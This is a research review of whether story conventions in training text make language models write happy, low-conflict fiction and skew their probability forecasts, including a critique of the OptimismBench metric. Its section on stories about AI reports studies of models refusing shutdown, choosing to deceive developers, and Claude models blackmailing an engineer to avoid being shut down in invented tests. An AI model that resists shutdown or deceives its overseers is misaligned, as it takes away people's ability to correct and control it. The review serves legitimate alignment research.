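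The models wrote tidier plots than the human authors. They left out subplots in 79% of their stories, compared with 57% for the human authors. The main character's choices settled the outcome in 69% of the models' stories and 46% of the human ones. The models were also more likely to resolve the plot through a character's inner understanding or acceptance (47% compared with 27%), while the human authors left more endings ambiguous.

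These habits resemble two of the fiction conventions, tidy resolution and success for the central character. They only partly resemble the second, because a character can make the decisive choice and lose everything as a result. A tidy ending can also be unhappy. Of the five models, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the tidiest endings and the bleakest settings, with 88% of its stories labelled "bleak and oppressive".

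Two differences weaken the comparison with human authors. The models worked from a short description of somebody else's story, which could easily have left out the subplots. Their stories were also shorter, averaging about 4,500 words in the test set compared with 6,400 for the human authors, which left less room for a second plot.

In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Payam (2026) reanalysed only the models' stories, because the prompts came from the human ones. Stories by two different models were 41% closer when the models had the same prompt than when their prompts were only similar. For the prompts with the closest matches, the difference was 25%. Payam describes this as convergence between models, but one would also expect it if the details of a prompt largely determine the plot. In that case, some of the tidiness in StoryScope could come from the prompts.

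In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, Nonaka and Perry (2025) compared character relationships in about 1,000 science fiction stories by two GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models with those in 168 human stories from Project Gutenberg. They scored the link between two characters as +1 if the pair appeared together mainly in passages with a positive tone, and as −1 otherwise. The average link ranged from +0.24 to +0.66 for the four models and was −0.06 for the human authors.

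The tone of a passage can misrepresent a relationship. A scene of two friends escaping from a fire would probably score −1, even though they are friends. The human stories also come mostly from an earlier period of science fiction, so part of the gap could reflect a change in taste. Still, the result agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding, reached by a very different method, that models avoid negative turns in a plot.

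Rettberg and Wigers found that GPT-4o mini's stories were both happy and uneventful. They asked it for 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities, or 11,800 in all. In most of those they read, the main character lives in or returns to a small town, settles a minor conflict and brings the community together by reviving a tradition, often with a festival. In American stories, a woman leaves a stressful job in the city and saves the town from a developer. In a Ghanaian story, the village's young people have forgotten its dances. The researchers closely read stories from only some countries and tested one small model, so their results are weak evidence of how common the plot is in stories for other countries or from other models.

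Chat models therefore do not simply reproduce the conventions of fiction, or their stories would contain its danger and conflict as well as its happy endings. Elkins suggests two causes. Safety training may suppress the conflict that stories need, and the growing share of web text in training data may add fan fiction with predictable plots. Rettberg and Wigers also mention both kinds of cause, and note that GPT-4o mini learned to refuse requests involving harassment or extremism, subjects central to many novels. None of these authors tested which cause matters more.

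### The same model before and after post-training

To separate the two causes, researchers need to compare a model with its own earlier versions. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four checkpoints (saved versions) of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model and the versions saved after three successive stages of post-training, which were training on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with rewards for checkable answers. All four had the same pretraining, so the novels and web pages in it cannot explain any differences between them.

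The team collected 3,353 human stories, of which 3,023 had appeared in *The New Yorker*. They cut each story 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the way through and had every checkpoint write five continuations from each point. Each continuation could be compared with what the human author wrote after the same opening. A classifier labelled the main emotion in every sentence. The results below are for the *New Yorker* stories.

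| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, and the final model wrote less than half as much. Post-training replaced strong emotion with neutral narration. The shares of sentences expressing warmth and sadness stayed fairly stable after the first stage, so it is not clear that post-training made the stories happier. Neutral narration can also describe a sad ending, and the researchers did not record what happened to the characters.

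Li and colleagues argue against seeing this as good editing, even though editors also cut melodrama. The base model used less neutral narration than human writers, while the final model used more and was further from the human level. (For conflict, the rounded figures in the table show that the final model was closer to the human level than the base model.) Li and colleagues also point out that *The New Yorker* has professional editors, yet its stories are far more emotional than the final model's. The gap was smaller for amateur fiction. Conflict and surprise together made up 23% to 27% of sentences in the two amateur collections, only 6 or 7 percentage points more than in the final model's stories.

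The base model's high level of conflict is consistent with it having learned in pretraining that stories contain frequent dramatic events. Li and colleagues suggest that emotionally charged genres are over-represented in web text, though they did not check the data. However, the base model's figures are the least reliable in the study. Its prompt contained only the opening of each story, while the other checkpoints' prompts also included instructions to continue to the conclusion in the same tone. Its continuations of *New Yorker* stories also averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors, and longer sentences are more likely to contain some conflict.

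The later checkpoints all had the same instructions, so comparisons among them are safer. On a measure of how unevenly a story moves between topics, the model was 15% below the human level after learning from example answers and 22% below after preference training. The final stage made no further difference. This suggests that preference training is one cause of the flatter stories, although the researchers could not identify which examples or rewards were responsible.

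They also compared base and chat versions of three models from other developers. In the *New Yorker* test, the combined share of conflict and surprise was 55–68% in the base versions and 33–39% in the chat versions. Post-training thus brought these models close to the human level of 41%, while it took OLMo down to about 20%. It reduced conflict and surprise in every case, but the very low share in the final OLMo model may be partly peculiar to that model.

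### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Post-training can also leave a model with habits that are rare in all of its training data. Hamilton and Mimno asked four small models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara and professions such as clockmaker and librarian. About half featured a lighthouse.

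To look for the source, the researchers counted these words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the training data of OLMo 3. The table shows how often three of them appear per million words.

| | Models' stories | Contemporary novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

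The models used "Elias" about 900 times as often as the novelists did. The name is more common in post-training stories than in novels, but far too rare for simple imitation to explain how often the models use it. Only about 3,000 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. Many of the others were fan fiction about cartoons and video games, and some contained adult material.

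The words were more common in the later stages of training, appearing in 3.0% of the stories used as example answers, 8.0% of those in the preference data and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which gives a few inoffensive stories disproportionate influence, but they leave this for others to test. OLMo is the only one of the four models whose training data they could inspect, so it remains a guess that all four share a source.

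The study covers names, jobs and settings. Endings might behave differently, because an ending has to fit the plot, while a model can swap a name without changing anything else. Even so, the result suggests that counting the happy endings in a training set would not show how often the finished chat model writes one.

### How the two causes could combine

Pretraining and post-training could both contribute to happy endings. Suppose that 71% of the stories in a training set end happily, the same rate as in the film synopses. A base model that learned this rate would also end 71% of its stories happily, which is odds of about 2.5 to 1. In the standard mathematics of preference training, a fixed extra reward for one kind of answer multiplies the odds of that answer by a constant. If the reward for happy endings multiplied their odds by 6.5, the odds would rise to about 16 to 1, and the model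 would end 94% of its stories happily, the same rate as GPT-4 in the film study.

If only half of the stories in the training set ended happily, the same reward would produce 87% happy endings. In this example, post-training has a large effect, but the training text still matters. The numbers are only illustrative, because Tian and colleagues did not test GPT-4's base model and film synopses are a tiny part of any training set.

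The extra reward might depend on what is common in the training text. Li and colleagues cite research arguing that the people who rate answers for preference training systematically favour familiar text. If so, they would give higher ratings to familiar kinds of ending, and post-training would exaggerate a convention the model had already learned in pretraining.

The evidence that post-training affects models' stories is strongest for the loss of conflict, which Li and colleagues observed in four families of models with pretraining held constant. The cause of happy and tidy endings is still unknown. The film study, *StoryScope* and the study of 236 nationalities tested only chat models, so they don't show what the base models would have written. Researchers could extend the matched design by cutting human stories shortly before the end, having base and chat models finish them, and asking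 readers how things turned out for the main character in each version.

Even a clear result would not show what probabilities a model would give in a forecast. A model that had correctly learned that 29% of films end badly could still write a happy ending every time by always choosing the more likely ending. And a model that writes quiet stories may still overestimate the risk of real disasters such as shipwrecks.

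The two causes should affect forecasts differently. If models learn from pretraining text that dramatic events are frequent, and this carries over to real questions, base models should overestimate dangers at least as much as chat models do. If happy endings come mainly from post-training, chat models should be more optimistic than base models.

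## Does what a model learns from fiction reach its factual judgments?

The sentence "The rescue team set off at dawn" could come from a novel or an accident report, and a model that predicts the same continuation in both cases will often be wrong. The surrounding text usually contains clues to the genre, such as a case number or a line of dialogue, and a good text predictor uses them. If it infers the genre well, its answer to a question about a real company should depend on what it learned from news and business records, and hardly at all on novels.

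### A weighted average over genres

A formula makes this reasoning more precise. Let x be the prompt, y a possible continuation, and g a genre that the prompt might belong to. Then, adding up over all genres:

P(y | x) = Σ_g P(g | x) × P(y | x, g)

The overall probability of y is an average of its probabilities in each genre, weighted by how likely each genre is given the prompt.

Suppose a prompt describes a new business venture, and the only two genres are fiction and factual text. Such ventures succeed 80% of the time in fiction and 20% of the time in factual text, and the real success rate is also 20%. A model that gives fiction a 5% weight will put the probability of success at 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.23, or 23%, which is only three points too high.

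The same weight distorts a forecast much more when the event is rare. If ships sink in 30% of sea stories but on 0.1% of real voyages, a 5% weight on fiction produces a forecast of about 1.6%, or 16 times the real rate.

The prompt can also raise the weight on fiction. A detail ten times as common in fiction as in factual text multiplies the odds that the prompt is fiction by ten. Starting from 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, one such detail raises the odds to 10 to 19 and the weight to 34%. The forecast for the venture then rises from 23% to 41%. Dialogue, a dramatic opening or a named character with hopes and fears might all have this effect, and people often include them in ordinary questions, such as "Maya has put her last savings into the bakery. Will it survive?" But people also write this way about their own lives, as the high narrativity of Reddit posts in NarraDolma suggests. A story-like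 prompt may therefore shift the weight towards true anecdotes, which have biases of their own.

Inferring the genre correctly might not be enough to prevent bias. The formula treats genres as separate, but a model stores what it learns from all of them in the same parameters. Training on novels could therefore change what the model expects in factual text, making its forecasts too hopeful even when it gives no weight to the possibility that the text is fiction.

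Larger models should be better at recognising genres, but that may not remove the problem. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the training text. A model produces such answers because it predicts text well, so making it larger does not by itself help. In the venture example, 5% of such prompts could really come from stories, and 23% would then be the wrong forecast even though it predicts the text correctly. Post-training may reduce the weight a model gives to fiction by teaching it to treat questions as requests for information.

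### How well models keep fiction separate

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, easily tells famous fictional entities from real ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested it on 24 real entities and 24 well-known fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. They asked a question about each entity and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The model scored about 0.99 on a scale where 0 means that it cannot tell the two groups apart and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Versions of the model that they trained further on 10,000 fabricated documents about a single false claim were worse at this.

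Recognising Hogwarts as fictional is also an easy case, because many web pages describe it that way. A model that has learned a survival rate from thousands of adventure stories has no such description identifying the rate as fictional.

*Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) tested the effect of novels more directly by training two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. One version trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. The researchers then hid words in articles and novels that neither version had trained on.

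| Missing words guessed correctly | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| In Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| In novels | 54% | 66% |

Adding novels to the training text raised accuracy on novels by 12 points and lowered it on Wikipedia by 2, as one would expect if the model kept the two kinds of text largely separate. The 2-point loss may not come from fiction, since the model trained on both had a quarter less Wikipedia text to learn from. Training on novels also improved the model's guesses for some words in Wikipedia articles, including "you", "she", "could" and "want".

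The versions differed much more when they generated sentences without a prompt. The Wikipedia version wrote about elections, hockey and pop charts. About half of the mixed version's sentences involved dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions, although novels made up only a quarter of its training words. Sentences in novels may be shorter, which would explain part of the difference, and the sample contained only 50 sentences. Still, the result suggests that without context indicating the genre, a model can produce much more fiction than its share of the training text would predict. The lighthouses in chat models' stories show a similar mismatch between training text and output.

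BERT is far smaller than current models, and guessing missing words is a different task from forecasting. A model could guess most of the missing words in an article about start-ups and still badly misjudge how many start-ups survive.

*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that respond to stories. The researchers used short passages from 18 genres, each scored from 1 to 5 for narrativity, and recorded which internal components were more active when the text was more story-like. The clearest results came from "features", patterns in a model's internal activity that a separate program extracts. In Gemma-2-2B, 2,529 features met the researchers' threshold, and in Llama-3.1-8B, 1,211 did. These were less than 1% of the features in either model.

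In Llama, the narrative components were more active on prompts for a story about a teacher than on prompts for an explanation about one. A model would need an internal signal like this to infer genre. The researchers then switched off the narrative features and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of random features.

| Change in accuracy compared with random removal, in points | Gemma | Llama |
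|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right ending for a short English story | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Questions about stories from personal blogs | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Elementary science questions | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| FaithDial: keeping to supplied facts in a dialogue | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| BEGIN: keeping to supplied evidence | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The models clearly used these features to complete stories. If the same features also drew models towards answers that are false but make a good story, removing them should improve scores on all three truthfulness tests. Only TruthfulQA showed a noticeable improvement, and it barely exceeded the margin of error (±2.2 points). The figures compare removing narrative features with removing random ones, so a positive number can also mean that removing narrative features did less harm. This happened on Gemma's science questions,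 where the apparent gain was almost as large as the one on TruthfulQA.

The features respond to true stories as well as invented ones, and some seem to track little more than punctuation. So even a clear improvement in truthfulness would have been hard to attribute to fiction.

### Learning from documents labelled as fiction

Training on documents explicitly labelled as fictional gives much stronger evidence that models can fail to keep fiction separate from fact. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on fabricated documents, including about 10,000 in which the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Text before and after each document stated that its contents were entirely imaginary. Models interpret such labels correctly when the document is in their prompt. After training on the labelled documents, however, the model identified the claims as fictional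 only about 9% of the time, averaged across four sets of documents. Training on unlabelled versions produced slightly more resistance to the claims on average, so the labels made no clear difference.

Penman suggests this may happen because the label is short compared with the document. Training rewards a model for predicting every word, and most of the words support the claim. Changing the training can teach the model that a claim is fictional. When Penman used an extra module to adjust the training updates, the model described the claims as fictional about 91% of the time.

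Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had already found that marking documents as false weakened a model's belief only when the claims were egregious. The Sheeran claim seems egregious, yet labelling it false had no effect in Penman's test, so the two studies do not fully agree. Slocum and colleagues also distinguished belief from pretence. A model told to pretend that a false claim was true answered simple questions convincingly, but did much worse when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. Models trained on documents presenting the claim as true did better under this scrutiny.

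Models should find it easier to keep novels separate from fact than these documents. Penman's documents imitated news coverage and online discussions, and only the text around them revealed that they were invented. Novels show their genre on almost every page, through features such as dialogue and access to characters' thoughts. The fine-tuning also repeated one claim thousands of times without factual accounts of the same event, whereas pretraining includes both sea stories and shipping records. Penman mentions earlier research in which models learned to give more weight to sources that appeared reliable.

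These experiments also test single claims, while a fiction convention is a pattern across many stories. Researchers could test a pattern by inventing a type of venture that succeeds 80% of the time in stories labelled as fiction and 20% of the time in factual reports. They would train a model on both and then ask it how often such ventures really succeed. An answer of 35% would imply that the stories had a weight of 25% in the model's estimate.

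### Stories about AI

Fiction about AI is the best-studied case of fiction's possible influence on models. Much of this research concerns what models do, such as whether they resist being switched off. It can show that patterns from training text affect behaviour outside storytelling, but not that they affect forecasts. A model that refuses to shut down in a test might still give accurate odds that a company will fail. Simulated war games have the same limitation, since the models in them choose moves rather than make forecasts.

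Some of the early evidence comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if its developers added a given passage to the training text. The researchers applied them to a reply in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down because it enjoyed living and learning. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passages were largely science fiction about humanlike AI. The top one was a scene in which the computer Hal talks to a crew that is about to leave it behind. The second described a man close to death in a desert and did not involve AI.

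For two other replies, the most influential passages were almost all articles about the risks of AI. In one reply the assistant planned to make paperclips until resources ran out, and in the other it said its goal was to become superintelligent. A model can apparently learn to play the role of a dangerous AI from nonfiction as well as from novels.

The method has serious limits. It approximates the effect of small changes to a finished model, and the team could search only a fraction of the training text. They analysed pretrained models, although the replies came from a fine-tuned assistant. They did not retrain a model without the science fiction to see whether its reply changed.

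Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different text. They removed most writing about AI from one model's training text. For two others, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the text and showed AI behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then tested each model on two sets of questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the model's developers or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in only one of the sets.

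| Misaligned choices before post-training | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Favourable documents had a large effect, even in situations they did not cover. The effect of unfavourable documents was small and limited to the situations they covered, possibly because ordinary web text already contains plenty of similar writing.

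Some of these differences survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on favourable documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But after the same post-training, the model trained on extra unfavourable documents also made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Post-training can therefore preserve, remove or reverse patterns learned in pretraining.

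The experiment does not separate fiction from other writing. The added documents included science fiction and film plots, but also news articles, research papers and textbook chapters. The filter removed factual discussion of AI along with stories about hostile machines.

The test by Tice and colleagues comes closer to forecasting than most tests of behaviour, because its questions were designed to measure how a model predicts that an AI assistant will act. In that sense, documents about AI changed the models' predictions about AI. But there is no record of what real assistants did in these situations, so we can't tell whether a rate of 45% is too high or too low.

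Anthropic has gone further and attributed misbehaviour by its own Claude models to their training text. In invented test scenarios, some of these models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, one of them up to 96% of the time. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation much like the genre formula in *Teaching Claude Why*. They suggest that Claude treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in one. They think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

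News coverage made the claim sound more definite. Leistner (2026) ran under the headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. But according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, Anthropic's own statement attributed the behavior to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That wording also covers articles about AI risk, which Grosse and colleagues had found to be influential.

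Anthropic has better evidence that the misbehaviour comes from pretraining than that it comes from fiction. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account, describes running a reduced version of Anthropic's post-training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggests that post-training was failing to remove it rather than causing it. In a related sabotage test, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits their view that the model was playing a character from its pretraining text.

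They also trained models on stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories were clearly fictional and did not involve blackmail, yet training on them reduced misbehaviour in the tests. Training on both such stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This is good evidence that fiction can influence what a model does when nobody has asked for a story. It does not show that science fiction caused the original problem, because training without stories also worked. In a separate experiment, training on conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced average misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. The blackmail scenario was also an invented drama, so the new stories may have changed what Claude expects an AI to do in a drama without changing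 its judgments about ordinary situations.

### The case for a general effect

Rigby and colleagues make the broadest argument that story patterns affect models outside fiction. They begin by noting that people write most training text for other people, and that storytelling conventions are common well beyond novels. Even in therapeutic writing, people tend to describe their lives through conflict, outcome and personal change.

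Rigby and colleagues next argue that what a model learns in one setting can affect its behavior in others. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have also found that patterns of internal activity corresponding to traits such as flattery and deceptiveness appear across very different prompts. Rigby and colleagues infer that story patterns probably spread in the same way, and that they grow stronger as a conversation gets longer.

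Results from fine-tuning may not carry over to pretraining. When every fine-tuning example shows the same behaviour, nothing in training limits that behaviour to one setting. Pretraining mixes fiction with manuals, news and records, so a model that continues an accident report like a thriller makes worse predictions, and training pushes it to treat the two kinds of text differently. Penman's results show that this can fail when training concentrates on a few claims, but they do not show how often it fails in ordinary pretraining.

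Rigby and colleagues also discuss a study in which models played virtuous characters better than villains. The study's researchers mainly blamed safety training, but Rigby and colleagues reply that this training itself reflects the dominance of kind characters in human writing. This makes their hypothesis very hard to test, because almost any effect of post-training could count as an effect of stories.

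They take several objections seriously. First, training on human preferences changes a model so much that its later behaviour may be weak evidence of what it learned from its original training text. Second, plots and heroes do little to explain how models solve new mathematical problems and write working code, so technical and instructional writing may matter more than stories. Third, people in one experiment could tell a model's moral arguments from human ones better than chance, possibly because the model's were more polished. If models simply copied human storytelling, their writing should be harder to recognise. This objection is fairly weak, since post-training could add polish to text that still follows a story's structure.

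Rigby and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis and acknowledge that none of the studies they reviewed isolates the mechanism. They would consider the account false if, for instance, roles such as hero and underdog did not become more common in a model's answers as conversations grew longer. They would see strong support for it if fine-tuning on texts with classic story arcs changed a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks more than fine-tuning on neutral texts of the same length.

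Researchers could adapt the fine-tuning experiment to forecasts by asking the model for probabilities on real questions before and after training. Using both comedies and tragedies would help separate the effect of endings from that of story form. If forecasts of good outcomes rose after training on comedies and fell after training on tragedies, the endings would be the likely cause. If they moved in the same direction after both, story form or the fine-tuning itself would be a better explanation.

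## Do models rate good outcomes as too likely?

A model biased by the happy endings in fiction would give good outcomes too high a probability. OptimismBench, a benchmark published in July 2026, seems to show this error in most of the models it covers, but a different fault could produce the same main score. Studies that check forecasts against real outcomes have not found general optimism, and in medicine the errors have mostly been pessimistic.

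### Two questions about each scenario

For OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each on study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes but still finds some topics unfamiliar. In another, a clothing shop owner considers selling online for the first time. The scenarios give no base rates, and the researchers aimed for cases where a reasonable estimate would lie between 20% and 80%.

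The model answers two questions about each scenario in separate prompts. One asks for the probability that the student passes the exam, and the other asks for the probability that the student does not pass. The instructions tell the model to ignore whether the outcome would be good or bad. Cho and Koshiyama ask each question five or ten times, drop answers of exactly 50, which some models give much more often than others, and calculate a score called Skew:

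Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the answer about failure. If a model gives passing a 60% chance and failing a 50% chance, the part in brackets is 50% and the Skew is +10. Cho and Koshiyama read a positive Skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

On that reading, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic. Their scores ranged from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. The two pessimistic models were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), although the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. Newer models have since superseded all of these. When a scenario did state a base rate, the models repeated it and their answers summed to 100.

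Language made little difference to the scores. Cho and Koshiyama tested 17 models in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, and the average Skew ranged only from +6.5 in Korean to +8.1 in Russian. The typical spread was 1.5 points between languages for the same model and 7.2 points between models in the same language. The scores also did not match earlier findings about which languages have more positive text. This is slight evidence against the idea that models pick up a bias directly from the tone of their training text, though a model that learns from many languages could blend their influences.

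### Why Skew does not measure optimism

The formula is easier to interpret without the brackets:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping success and failure doesn't change this score. A model that gives success a 90% chance and failure a 20% chance scores +10. So does a model that gives success 20% and failure 90%, although its forecast is far more pessimistic. A measure of optimism should change sign when good and bad outcomes are swapped.

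| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | If the true chance of success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 | Much too optimistic on both questions |
| 50% | 70% | +20 | Right about success, too pessimistic about failure |
| 70% | 15% | −15 | Much too optimistic on both questions |

The 70/15 case comes from the benchmark's abstract, where Cho and Koshiyama use a start-up to illustrate the kind of distortion they want to detect. Their rule would classify it as pessimism, even though the model's probability for success is more than four times its probability for failure. They also report GPT-5.4's answers about the exam, 72% for passing and 20% for not passing, and call them pessimistic because the Skew is −8.

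A little algebra shows what is missing. Let *t* be the true chance of success in percent, *a* the model's error on the question about success, and *b* its error on the question about failure. Then:

P(success) = *t* + *a*

P(failure) = 100 − *t* + *b*

Skew = *a* + *b*

An optimist overrates success or underrates failure, so a natural measure of optimism is (*a* − *b*)/2. Skew is the sum *a* + *b*, which does not determine the difference between them. In the 80/20 case, *a* is +30 and *b* is −30, which gives a Skew of zero and an optimism of 30 points. In the 50/70 case, *a* is zero and *b* is +20, which gives a Skew of +20 and an optimism of −10.

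Skew therefore measures how far a model's probabilities for two opposite outcomes are from summing to 100%. It can still reveal errors. If the two answers sum to 113%, their errors must add up to 13 points, so at least one answer is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on a related rule of probability and found that persistent incoherence was a sign of inaccurate answers.

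Researchers had measured this kind of incoherence in models before. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgments often break the rules of probability in systematic, humanlike ways. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, reached a similar conclusion using claims whose truth is uncertain. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures incoherence as the absolute value of P(event) + P(no event) − 1, so totals of 113% and 87% count as equally bad. Cho and Koshiyama present the sign as their main addition. The sign shows whether a model assigns too much total probability or too little, but not which outcome the model favors.

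The benchmark paper describes Skew as a measure of internal coherence that uses no ground truth, and it attributes GPT-5.4-mini's score of about +13 to "joint inflation" rather than directional optimism. But it still calls the model optimistic in its main results.

### What the separate answers add

For six models, Cho and Koshiyama also report how far the average answer to each question was from 50. Adding 50 back gives the averages in the table. The last column, also calculated from their figures, is the average of each model's direct estimate of success and the estimate implied by its answer about failure.

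| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Combined estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Swapping success and failure changes the combined estimate but not Skew. The combined estimate cannot show whether a model is too optimistic, because the scenarios are invented and have no true success rate. But any assumed rate would be the same for every model, so the column can show which models rate success as more likely than others do.

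By this measure, the six models hardly differ. Haiku 4.5, which the benchmark classes as optimistic, and Sonnet 4.6, which it classes as pessimistic, both put success at about 47%. Gemini Pro 3.1, also classed as optimistic, has the lowest estimate. Its positive Skew comes entirely from giving failure a high probability. The figures come from a pilot with five runs, and dropping answers of 50 may have left each model with a slightly different set of questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. The large differences in Skew mostly reflect how much total probability the models assign.

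Cho and Koshiyama interpret the split differently. They describe Sonnet's estimates of failure as nearly accurate and conclude that it underestimates opportunities rather than overestimating risks. But those estimates average 48.9%, which would be accurate only if about half of such undertakings failed. If 70% failed, Sonnet would be underestimating risks and overestimating opportunities.

The same formula is more problematic when the answers are not probabilities. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action and how strongly they would recommend the alternative. Six models had negative scores, from −13 to −70, and the researchers inferred that models become cautious when they give advice. They also had models rate the significance of opportunities and of risks. All seven scored between +16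 and +42, and the researchers took this to mean that models give more weight to opportunities than to risks.

Such ratings don't have to sum to 100. The benefits and the dangers of a heart operation can both be very important, and a model that rated each at 90 would score +80 without favouring either. In one advice scenario, a council can approve a plan for bike lanes as it stands or shelve it for further study, and someone who wanted the plan amended could reasonably recommend neither. Llama 3.3's score of about −70 means that its two ratings summed to roughly 30 on average. That is hard to describe as caution, because the score would be the same whether the model rated both options low or gave the bold one almost nothing.

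### Agreeing with the question

A model would also get a positive Skew if it overrated whatever outcome the question named. Adding five points to every answer would raise its score by ten, even if it had no preference for good outcomes. Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence" for people's tendency to agree with a question as worded. Cho and Koshiyama write that asking paired questions separates the bias they measure from acquiescence, but acquiescence raises both answers in a pair and therefore raises the score.

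Whether models have this habit is less clear. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several models in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned towards answering "no", whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that this test used almost 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts. Its own tests found leanings in both directions, and it cites a 2024 study of nine models and 2,578 pairs of questions, which found that models generally do not share people's response biases.

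These results make it uncertain whether a tendency to agree explains the 14 positive scores. However, they come from questions with one-word answers, and a model that leans towards "no" on those might still give percentages that are too high. A simple control would use pairs in which neither outcome is good or bad, such as whether a train will arrive at platform 1 or platform 2 of a two-platform station. If a model's answers also summed to 113% there, the excess would not come from favouring good outcomes.

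### Base and chat models

If happy endings come mainly from post-training, chat models should be more optimistic than base models. Cho and Koshiyama tested eleven pairs of base and chat models, with the same pretraining within each pair. In model names, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Base Skew | Chat Skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
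| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

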